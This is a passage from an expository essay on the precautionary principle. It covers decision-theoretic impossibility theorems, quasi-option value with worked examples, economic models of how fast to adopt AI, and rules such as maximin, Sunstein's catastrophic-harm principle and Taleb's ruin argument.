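A defender can reply that a limit on total risk is supposed to make decisions depend on one another, just as a family that can afford either of two cars may not be able to afford both. The ministry could treat the 2% as a budget and give each product a share. Early applicants might then use up the budget before somebody invented a better pesticide, so Stefánsson's practical complaint still has some force. But this problem is much more tolerable than a rule that makes a hospital's choices circular.

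In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results using judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can consistently combine their members' opinions on connected questions. A standard kind of example in this field resembles the pesticide case. Suppose one member of a three-person committee would approve both pesticides, another would approve only the first, and the third would approve only the second. Each pesticide wins by two votes to one, but two of the three members oppose approving the pair. A group can therefore approve each part but reject the whole even if no member believes in a precautionary principle.

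### Stewart's stronger theorems

Peterson thought his theorem could be extended to incommensurable values. He suggested that if two options are incomparable and choosing one is rational, choosing the other must be rational too. Boyer-Kassem doubted that the extension would work, because both the Archimedean condition and total order would need rewriting.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, makes the extension without using Peterson's suggestion, which he shows can fail. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to value a valley. One ranks a nature reserve first, a small quarry second and a large mine third, and the other reverses the order. The reserve and the quarry are incomparable, since each beats the other on one ranking. But someone who accepts only options that are best on at least one ranking can choose the reserve and not the quarry, which is best on neither.

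Stewart replaces rankings with a *choice function*, which only identifies the acceptable options on a menu. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they are incomparable. He also lets some likelihoods be incomparable. Both of Peterson's theorems still hold, even without the assumptions of dominance, total order and exact compensation.

The first theorem then has only two premises, covariance and the rule about the total chance of a fatal outcome. A defender can avoid the contradiction by dropping the part about ties, and Stewart accepts that some would want to. Rejecting covariance instead would mean denying that it's better for the million-death disaster to be the less likely one.

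The second theorem also has two premises. The first is a version of the difference rule for options that each have a single catastrophic outcome. The second is that in at least one pair of options like the old and new treatments, the more dangerous option is acceptable. These premises contradict each other immediately, because under the rule, the more dangerous option is never acceptable. Boyer-Kassem had already suspected that the conflict was this direct.

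Because the theorem is so simple, a defender has fewer ways to avoid its conclusion. Believing that cures and deaths are incommensurable isn't enough, because someone who believes this might still find the new treatment acceptable. If they do, even once, they have to give up the difference rule.

In one respect, though, Stewart's premise is stronger than Stefánsson's. The extra risk in Stewart's pair must be large enough to count as "sufficient", which is a full percentage point in the examples here. A defender who allows only smaller increases can accept Treatment 2 over Treatment 1 and still reject Stewart's premise. Stefánsson's argument from small steps is the better reply to that defender, although it assumes transitivity.

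Defenders can also restrict the principle to cases where nobody can say that one outcome is more likely than another. Stefánsson agrees that his results don't apply there, though he thinks we are almost never in such complete ignorance. Stewart's theorems don't cover these cases either. But the difference rule would be useless in them, because it works by comparing likelihoods.

Finally, a defender can refuse to divide outcomes into catastrophic and non-catastrophic ones. Peterson allows the boundary to be vague, but Stewart notes that drawing any boundary requires strong assumptions about how well we can measure value. Without one, a precautionary rule would have to become gradually stricter as outcomes got worse, making it look more like ordinary decision theory. Stewart prefers to keep both trade-offs and precaution but apply them one after the other.

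### Versions that don't rank options

These theorems apply only to principles that determine which option to choose. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only removes an excuse for delay. It doesn't rank a government's options by their risk of catastrophe, so two governments could both obey it and still disagree about the new treatment. It therefore can't conflict with any condition on how to rank the treatments.

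Peterson objects to vague formulations for a different reason, calling the principle "normatively empty" until its advocates agree on a version that specifies what to do in every case. His own example suggests this is too harsh. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them a new drug, TGN1412, at almost the same time. A duty to see how one volunteer reacts before dosing the next wouldn't determine which drugs are worth testing, but it would have prohibited what the researchers did.

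Boyer-Kassem calls this kind of principle a procedural requirement, because it governs how people choose rather than what they choose. The *Pfizer* court's demand for a risk assessment before a ban is another example. Other writers want people to be cautious when deciding which outcomes and options to consider, or use the precautionary principle to choose a decision rule. Stewart notes that they may regard Peterson's theorems as an attack on a straw man, but he takes no position on whether they are right. A procedural duty can still be a bad idea. For example, testing volunteers one at a time could lead to many deaths if it delayed a vaccine during a fast-moving epidemic. But showing this takes evidence about epidemics and vaccines, which the theorems don't provide.

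Peterson himself accepts a precautionary principle about beliefs. He thinks risk assessors should be more willing to mistake a safe substance for a dangerous one than a dangerous substance for a safe one. If the researchers had expected TGN1412 to be dangerous, they might have given it to one volunteer at a time. But he doesn't think people need proof that a substance is safe before they may believe it is. Many people already believe that genetically modified food is safe, and he doesn't see why they should change their minds without a reason.

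Building caution into beliefs has a drawback that Peterson doesn't discuss. Suppose a scientist thinks a chemical has a 2% chance of causing harm but reports 10% to be safe. If the regulator also treats a missed harm as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision counts caution twice, and the regulator can't tell. It would be better for the scientist to report 2% and for the regulator to express all the caution in how heavily it weighs a missed harm, as in Kaivanto's model. Peterson's theorems don't rule out that approach, because a regulator who minimizes expected loss can satisfy all of his conditions.

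## Working out what waiting is worth

A regulator who minimizes expected loss may do better by delaying an activity that looks worthwhile if she is likely to learn more soon and nobody could undo any harm it caused. Sunstein builds his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he wants them to buy an "option" to prevent it later.

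A house buyer might buy a similar option by paying the seller €2,000 to keep a house off the market for a month. She won't get the money back, but she can have the roof inspected before she decides whether to buy. A regulator usually gets its option by giving up some of the activity's benefits for a while, or by spending money on protection that may turn out to be unnecessary. Sunstein's principle doesn't set a maximum for how much a regulator should give up or spend, so the regulator needs a way to calculate one.

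The method dates from 1974 and comes from the French economist Claude Henry and from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the paper behind Sunstein's redwood forest example. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, being able to decide later has extra value only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. This value doesn't depend on aversion to risk, so even people who care only about the average outcome should count it.

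### A two-period example

Suppose an activity brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. The danger is the same whether the activity starts now or in the second period, and stopping it later doesn't prevent the loss. If we ignore interest, starting now is worth

10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 5

A regulator who compares this with never starting, which is worth 0, will approve the activity.

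Waiting for one period gives up the first period's gain of 10. If the regulator learns nothing in the meantime, starting in the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she won't start at all and waiting is worth 0. But suppose she learns before the second period whether the activity is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is, in which case she starts it and gains 10. Otherwise she never starts it and loses nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than starting now. If she ignored what she could learn, she would make the wrong decision.

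The quasi-option value here is 4, the difference between waiting (9) and the better of the two choices the regulator could commit to today (5). Some economists would compare the 9 with the value of never starting and call the whole 9 the option value. The OECD prefers the narrower definition, which implies that the regulator should pay up to 4 to keep her options open, on top of the benefits she has already given up.

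The decision depends heavily on the 10% figure. If *p* is the chance of harm, starting now is worth 20 − 150*p* and waiting for the truth is worth 10(1 − *p*). Starting now is better when *p* is below about 7%. Between 7% and 13%, a regulator who ignores the chance to learn more approves the activity too early. Above 13%, she rejects it when she should wait, since she might be able to approve it later. At 20%, for instance, starting now is worth −10 but waiting is worth 8. The prospect of learning can therefore delay an activity, but it can also prevent a permanent ban.

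### When waiting also causes permanent losses

Waiting in this example loses only one period's benefits. But waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as when patients die while a drug goes through an extra trial. The regulator has to subtract any such loss from the 9. If the loss is more than 4, starting now is better, even though the activity might cause irreversible harm and the regulator would soon learn whether it does. Sunstein agrees that anyone applying his principle must allow for such losses.

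Money spent on a precaution can be impossible to recover too. The economist Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low "cannot instantly reduce the abatement capital stock", meaning the equipment already built (quoted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000, *Scientific progress and irreversibility*). The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat business investment similarly. In a passage that the OECD quotes, they argue that a company that builds a factory gives up the option of waiting for news about demand, and should count that lost option as part of the factory's cost.

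A made-up example shows how to weigh the sunk cost of acting early against the permanent damage that waiting could cause. A government can make a power station install a filter that costs €40 million. There is a 50% chance that the smoke permanently damages the soil, and a study will settle the question in a year. If the study finds that the smoke is harmful, the filter will still be worth buying. Requiring the filter now costs €40 million. If the government waits, there is a 50% chance that no filter is needed and a 50% chance that the filter is needed after a year of damage. Waiting is cheaper on average if that year's damage would be less than €40 million.

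Now suppose the power station could resell the filter for €30 million if the smoke proved harmless. Requiring it immediately would cost only €25 million on average, and waiting would be cheaper only if the year's damage were less than €10 million. The harder it is to recover the cost of a precaution, the stronger the case for delaying it. A government can strengthen the case for acting early by choosing measures it can undo, such as leasing the filter or burning cleaner coal for a year.

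Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. People sometimes argue that governments should postpone emissions cuts because climate science is advancing quickly and they can't recover money spent on unnecessary controls. The OECD replies that warming continues during the delay, so the calculation has to include the extra damage. Gollier and colleagues suspect that the irreversibility of emissions matters less than it seems. Being unable to remove carbon dioxide from the air only restricts people if they will one day want to remove more than they emit, which they considered rather unlikely. That was easier to believe in 2000 than it is today, because climate modellers now study overshoot scenarios in which people would want to remove more than they emit.

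### Whether better science later justifies restraint now

In the two-period example, the activity either goes ahead or doesn't. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value need modification when people can choose any level of development in between. Many environmental problems involve this kind of choice. For example, a country decides how much fuel to burn each year, and the harm depends on how much pollution has built up.

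Gollier and colleagues model a choice of this kind, in which people consume a good in two periods and it may turn out to be toxic. Any damage comes in the second period and depends on consumption in both. To isolate the effect of learning, they compare two societies that have the same beliefs about the danger today, but only one expects useful scientific results before the second period. They ask whether that society should consume less in the first period.

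Expecting to learn how dangerous the good is has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. People will be able to adjust their later consumption to the actual danger, so they have less need to cut back before they know whether they have to. But this also makes their future consumption more variable, because they will consume a lot if the good proves safe and little if it proves toxic. Economists call people *prudent* if they save more when their future income becomes riskier, and prudent people will want to consume less now in response to this variability.

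Which effect is larger depends on how people value consumption. Let *v* be the function that turns second-period consumption into wellbeing. *Absolute risk aversion*, which measures how much people dislike risk, is −v″/v′. Prudence is −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues find that expecting better information leads to more restraint now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

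In a standard family of utility functions, a single number, γ, determines how much people dislike risk. At a consumption level *c*, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. A society with γ below 1 would accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves its consumption. It would be indifferent if γ were exactly 1 and would refuse if γ were above 1.

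So the bolder society should consume less while it waits for the results, and the more risk-averse society should consume more. The bolder society plans to consume a great deal if the good proves safe, and saving now lets it take more advantage of that. The more risk-averse society benefits from the results mainly because they will let it avoid the worst outcomes, so it has less need to protect itself in advance.

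Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and find that adding an irreversibility constraint hardly changes them. In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich write that once effects like these are included, there is "a weak economic basis" for the intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility. Sunstein's principle is therefore better supported for all-or-nothing decisions, such as clearing an ancient forest, than for pollutants that build up gradually. The result also concerns only how much people expect to learn, so it doesn't show that greater scientific doubt today justifies more restraint when there is no prospect of resolving it.

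### Learning by waiting and learning from use

The two-period example assumed that people would learn the truth whether or not anyone carried out the activity. This is plausible for a chemical that toxicologists can test on animals, but less so for a technology whose effects depend on how millions of people use it. Two economic models of AI reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt it, largely because they make different assumptions about whether people can learn the truth without adopting it.

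Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that every sector of the economy can use and that improves faster than the old one. It may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In their numerical example, the initial chance of there ever being a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

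They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and typically speeding up later. In their example, half of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

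In this model, a better technology should take longer to adopt because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. If people discount the future at 4% a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. Faster growth also makes the benefits worth more in total, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a disaster could leave a sector with the damage forever. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

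These waiting times are sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points in the 60-year case. They also depend on the new technology being no better than the old one at the start. With the example's numbers, the model's formula gives no adoption for about 18 years in the 2.6% case and nine years in the 3.8% case, which would be a strange recommendation for a technology that is already useful.

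In the model, companies that decide for themselves adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage, and they may start with the wrong sectors. For example, disinformation written by AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would correct this. If the government doesn't know enough to set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen far enough.

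Acemoglu was one of more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Business & Finance. The economist Joshua Gans challenges the economic argument for such delays in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He argues that if regulators learn about harms only when people use AI, this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

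His model, in a January 2024 draft, has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. For example, if 30% of the economy adopts a harmful system, there is a 30% chance that regulators find out before the second period. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period but causes damage of 50 per period if the technology is harmful. If regulators had no chance to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 20%.

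If the chance of harm is 21%, first-period adoption loses 0.5 on average. But if adoption is reversible, full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 79% chance of gaining 10 in the second period. The two periods together are worth 7.4 on average, so a regulator should adopt the technology to find out.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator has to limit how much she locks in. Let μ be the chance of harm and *x* the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period. Provided she plans to extend AI to the whole economy if she sees no harm, the expected value over both periods is

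(1 + x)(10 − 50μ) + 40μx(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. She discovers harm with probability μ*x*, and can then spare the remaining share, 1 − *x*, a net loss of 40. Learning is worth nothing if *x* is 0, because she discovers nothing, or if *x* is 1, because nothing is left to spare.

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, a laboratory always discovers any harm by the end of that period, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

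| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning in the laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 21% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which favours slow adoption. They assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. When adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to speed up or slow down, because the regulator can adopt the technology now and still abandon it if a problem emerges.

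Each assumption suits some harms better than others. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he considers misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers hard to assess unless the technology is in real use.

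But real use can be small in scale. If an AI tutor directly harms one pupil in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 pupils should produce about ten cases, and adding millions more pupils would teach researchers little more about that harm. A large rollout reveals more about effects that appear only at scale, such as changes in the job market or in what a whole generation learns, but these are often the hardest to reverse.

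Both papers use education as an example. Gans points out that generative AI could demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but could also give them personalized ways to learn. He adds that laboratory tests can miss such wider effects. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning. If both are right, AI in schools belongs in the table's fourth column, and Gans's argument for full adoption would not apply. In that column, the regulator should start with part of the economy if the chance of harm is low enough.

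Slow harms also weaken the case for learning from use. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals the truth within one period, but asbestos can take decades to cause disease. A regulator who watched asbestos workers for five years would have learned very little, while the number of people exposed kept growing.

### What the calculation needs

These calculations require probabilities, and a regulator often has none she can defend. In the two-period example, an expert who puts the chance of harm at 5% should start now, while one who puts it at 10% should wait. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters too. They say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their model needs. The OECD's answer to the lack of reliable probabilities is that waiting may also produce better information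 about them. That can be a reason to wait, but the regulator still doesn't know how much she should give up by waiting.

Researchers have published few estimates of quasi-option value for environmental decisions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a much larger value. People were willing to pay less for cleaner water immediately because they would lose the chance to spend a year learning more. The reduction was more than 75% of what they would pay on average, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

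The regulator also needs a date by which she will know more. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she learns the truth before the second period. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, because she won't start the activity without an answer, while starting now is worth 5. Waiting is better only if the chance of an answer is above about 56%. If the activity could bring benefits for many periods, a regulator who has no answer by the deadline could use the same argument to keep waiting indefinitely. To avoid this, she should decide in advance which studies she is waiting for and treat a missed deadline as evidence that the next one may be missed too.

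Finally, someone has to be able to act on the answer. Suppose the delay is certain to reveal whether the activity is harmful, but its supporters gain so much influence in the meantime that there is only a 60% chance of blocking it if it is. Waiting would be worth 9 if the block always worked. A 40% chance of failure, in the 10% of cases where the activity is harmful, reduces this by 0.4 × 0.1 × 140 = 5.6, to 3.4. That is less than the value of starting now, but more than the value of a permanent ban, which is still 0. The chance of blocking a harmful activity has to be above about 71% for waiting to be better than starting now.

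Legal power to stop a harmful technology may not be enough if there is nothing to replace it with. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early military requirements led engineers to concentrate on particular reactor designs instead of others that might have been safer and more efficient. He worries that AI companies could also concentrate on a few designs, leaving regulators with no good alternative when harms appear. He wants governments to fund research into other designs before anyone knows whether they will be needed. This is another way of buying an option, and it doesn't require delaying the technology already in use.

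## Choosing a rule when the worst outcome is catastrophic

Giving something up to keep options open helps a regulator who will learn something useful before she has to decide. Sometimes she has to decide with what she already knows, which may be only that a catastrophe is possible and that its probability lies somewhere in a wide range. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases. These rules are easiest to compare using a single example.

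Suppose the regulator can allow full release of a new technology, a staged release to fewer users, or no release. Full release brings a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe. Staged release brings 6 or loses 200. No release brings 0 whatever happens. The chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is the same for both kinds of release, and experts agree only that it is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected values are

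Full release: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Staged release: 6(1 − p) − 200p = 6 − 206p

| Chance of catastrophe | Full release | Staged release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 5.79 | 0 |
| 2% | −10.2 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 5% | −40.5 | −4.3 | 0 |

Full release has the highest expected value if *p* is below about 0.5%, staged release if *p* is between 0.5% and 2.9%, and no release if *p* is above 2.9%.

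The regulator could get a single number by treating every value in the range as equally likely. The average is then 2.55%, and staged release is slightly better, at about 0.75. But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this method arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal. If the regulator gave slightly more weight to the higher estimates, raising her average to 3%, she would choose no release.

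### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

*Maximin* is the simplest rule that doesn't use probabilities. The regulator finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are −1,000, −200 and 0, so she chooses no release. Lowering the top of the probability range from 5% to 2% doesn't change her choice. Lowering it to one in a billion wouldn't either, even though the expected value of full release would then be almost exactly 10.

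In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. John Harsanyi and other economists made a similar objection in the 1970s, after John Rawls used maximin to defend his principles of justice. They argued that people would follow the rule only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein illustrates the problem with two options. The first almost guarantees great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is slightly better than terrible.

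Sunstein thinks the objection fails against people who recommend maximin only when nobody can assign probabilities, because the example depends on the probabilities it states. But he accepts that a version of the objection could work under *bounded uncertainty*, his term for knowing only that a probability lies within some range. Suppose experts agreed that *p* was between 0.02% and 0.05%. Full release would be worth at least 9.5 on average, and a regulator who followed maximin would give that up to avoid a risk that everyone considered small.

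Maximin is therefore easiest to defend in complete ignorance, but some economists deny that people are ever completely ignorant. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and this doesn't show that dogs never face uncertainty. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, even though nobody would act on it.

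This shows that complete ignorance is possible, but Sunstein concedes that regulators seldom face it. They can usually give a rough probability range, such as "above 1% but below 5%", and a rule that ignores this information will often be too cautious.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but restricts it to cases where it makes sense. His *core precautionary principle*, published in 2006, takes three conditions from Rawls and adds the requirement of realism mentioned earlier:

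- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she can hardly accept.
- The outcomes she considers are realistic.

Sunstein quotes a choice that Gardiner uses to motivate the principle. Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably choose A.

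In the three-option example, whether Gardiner's principle applies depends largely on what the benefits are. If the 6 and the 10 stand for a slightly more convenient phone, the regulator may care little about them, and the principle supports not releasing. If they stand for treatments for a common disease, the regulator has reason to care about them, so the second condition fails. The first condition holds only partly, because the experts agree on a range. When a condition fails, the principle neither forbids nor permits release.

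Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all the conditions held to the highest degree. Real cases usually meet some conditions better than others. A regulator might have almost no idea of the probabilities but care moderately about the gains. In the passages Sunstein quotes, neither Rawls nor Gardiner explains how to weigh one condition against the other.

Sunstein objects mainly that the principle is either trivial or inapplicable. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe, but governments seldom argue about precautions that cost almost nothing. Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions because the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care so little about the cost, since following maximin would probably raise energy prices enough to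 cause significant unemployment and poverty.

Gardiner and Sunstein seem to be estimating the costs of different policies. Gardiner's estimate is for stabilizing emissions, while Sunstein has in mind a government that spends whatever it takes to remove the worst case. The first cost might be acceptable even if the second isn't. But the second condition still isn't met, because people care about even a manageable cost. Gardiner would do better to say that the gains forgone must be small compared with the catastrophe, although that makes the principle look more like benefit-cost analysis.

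The first and last conditions are also in some tension. If the regulator can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, she must know something about its probability. Sunstein suggests that the conditions are compatible if she knows some outcomes are extremely unlikely but cannot assign probabilities to the rest. An entomologist might rule out a plague of giant locusts and still have no idea whether a new pesticide will kill bees.

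*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner more broadly, arguing that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution. It disputes his claim that the core principle matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. A captain who slows down in fog and posts a lookout is being cautious without comparing worst outcomes, but a captain who has to choose between two channels still needs some way to choose, and Gardiner is trying to supply one.

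### Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein's principle for catastrophes has changed a good deal since 2006. His original Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle was that governments should take special precautions against the worst outcomes, but it did not specify how large those precautions should be. He warned even then that eliminating the worst case can cause far more serious problems than it solves.

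Sunstein's *Maximin* lists four conditions under which eliminating the worst case may be sensible. In the first, the worst case is very bad and not improbable. In the second, it is very improbable but so bad that precaution still passes an expected-value test. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis already covers these two. In the third, the probabilities are completely unknown. In the fourth, there are "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.

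By 2024, Sunstein had reduced the decision to two questions: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and what would people lose by avoiding it? He thinks regulators can often answer both even when they can't assign probabilities. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. But the second is more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the case for maximin is much stronger.

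The same reasoning can favour taking a risk. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, since a ban loses nothing. Sunstein would consider *maximax*, the rule that picks the option with the best possible outcome, because the possible loss is so small compared with the possible gain.

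When uncertainty is bounded, he also recommends *breakeven analysis*, which means checking whether a decision would be worthwhile across the whole range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method can't settle the three-option example by itself, because staged release is worthwhile if *p* is 2% but not if it is 5%. It does show that the regulator should ask whether *p* is above or below 2.9%, which may be easier to judge than its exact value.

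To show why the cost of caution matters, Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each with a catastrophic outcome of unknown probability. If removing each worst case cost 1% of national income, the society could remove ten, though painfully, but removing 1,000 would cost ten times its income. A rule that considers one catastrophe at a time does not account for this total cost.

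Sunstein's questions are sensible, but they leave the regulator a lot of discretion. Two regulators could disagree about whether a loss of 200 is bearable for the sake of a likely gain of 6, and both could claim to follow his principle. He acknowledges this, and describes part of the 2024 article as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

In *A Climate of Risk*, Hartzell-Nichols defends a similarly named principle, the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, for climate policy. She pairs it with a decision-making framework and wants people to reconsider what precaution is about before they use it to justify a policy. She starts from the ways climate change is harmful, whereas Sunstein starts from the mistakes that people and governments make about very large losses. A government that didn't make such mistakes would have less reason to adopt Sunstein's principle,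 but climate change would still cause the harms that concern Hartzell-Nichols.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use *ruin* to mean a loss from which nobody can recover, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't bet again. Their principle requires near-certainty that an activity is safe and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. They would apply it only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They leave harm that stays in one place to ordinary benefit-cost analysis.

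Taleb and colleagues give two main arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. Suppose an activity has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin. Accepting it once may seem reasonable, but the same reasoning would justify accepting it again. After *n* such risks, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% after 100 risks, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

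The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking the risk indefinitely and it doesn't shrink fast enough. If each new risk were half as large as the last, starting from one in 10,000, the total could never exceed one in 5,000. The argument gives a government a good reason to limit the total risk of ruin it accepts over time, but it doesn't show that the government must refuse every risk that adds to that total.

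The second argument is that even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs any finite gain. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite harm.

By this measure, however, the permanent loss of one beetle species would also be infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by focusing on the complete destruction of a system or of something irreplaceable in it, but then permanence alone no longer makes a harm infinite. They also assert that potential gains are "necessarily finite". But a gain can last as long as a loss. Wiping out a disease, for example, benefits every later generation, and we can add up those benefits over time just as we add up harms.

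The loss of humanity's future may not be infinite either. If humanity already faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, it would survive for about another 1,000 years on average. Destroying it now would therefore take away about 1,000 years of humanity's expected future, which is an enormous but finite loss.

A more practical objection is that many activities carry some chance of ruin. As with the drought-resistant wheat, either approving a new crop or banning it could end in disaster. If ruin counts as infinite harm, any chance of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite. Both choices then have the same expected harm, and a 50% chance of ruin counts the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance.

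Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are "practically of probability zero". They think we can ignore ordinary natural variations because the Earth has survived trillions of them every day for more than three billion years. This is a reasonable way to avoid paralysis, but it amounts to a minimum-probability threshold. That conflicts with their argument about infinite harm, which holds that any uncertainty about a probability produces infinities again, even when we expect the probability to be zero.

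They can still defend the restriction to harm that spreads. They distinguish quantities with *thin tails*, such as human weight, from those with *fat tails*, such as wealth. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. The total of independent, local harms stays fairly predictable, but when the parts of a system depend on each other, one event can do more harm than all the others combined. Before the 2008 financial crash, banks had become increasingly interdependent while the data since the 1980s looked stable, so people who relied on past losses badly underestimated the danger.

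A regulator can often find out whether harm could spread without knowing how likely it is, for example by checking whether a modified organism can reproduce in the wild. This test seems the most useful part of the ruin argument, although it doesn't settle every case. Taleb and colleagues used the argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms but a milder approach to nuclear energy, whose harms they considered more limited and better understood. Ten years later, Sunstein thought both modified crops and nuclear power looked "badly out of date" as examples of dangers that call for maximin.

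### Avoiding catastrophe first

A decision-maker can prioritize avoiding catastrophe without treating it as infinitely bad. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel do this with *lexical utilities*, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In Stewart's summary, the decision-maker first avoids catastrophe and then maximizes expected value.

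If a loss of 200 counts as catastrophic, not releasing wins at the first step, whether *p* is 5%, 2% or one in a billion, because it is the only option with no chance of catastrophe. When the risk is tiny, the rule therefore has the same drawback as maximin. Unlike maximin, however, it can take account of how likely a catastrophe is. If every option carried some danger, a regulator who knew the probabilities could choose the one with the smallest chance of catastrophe, even if its worst outcome was slightly worse.

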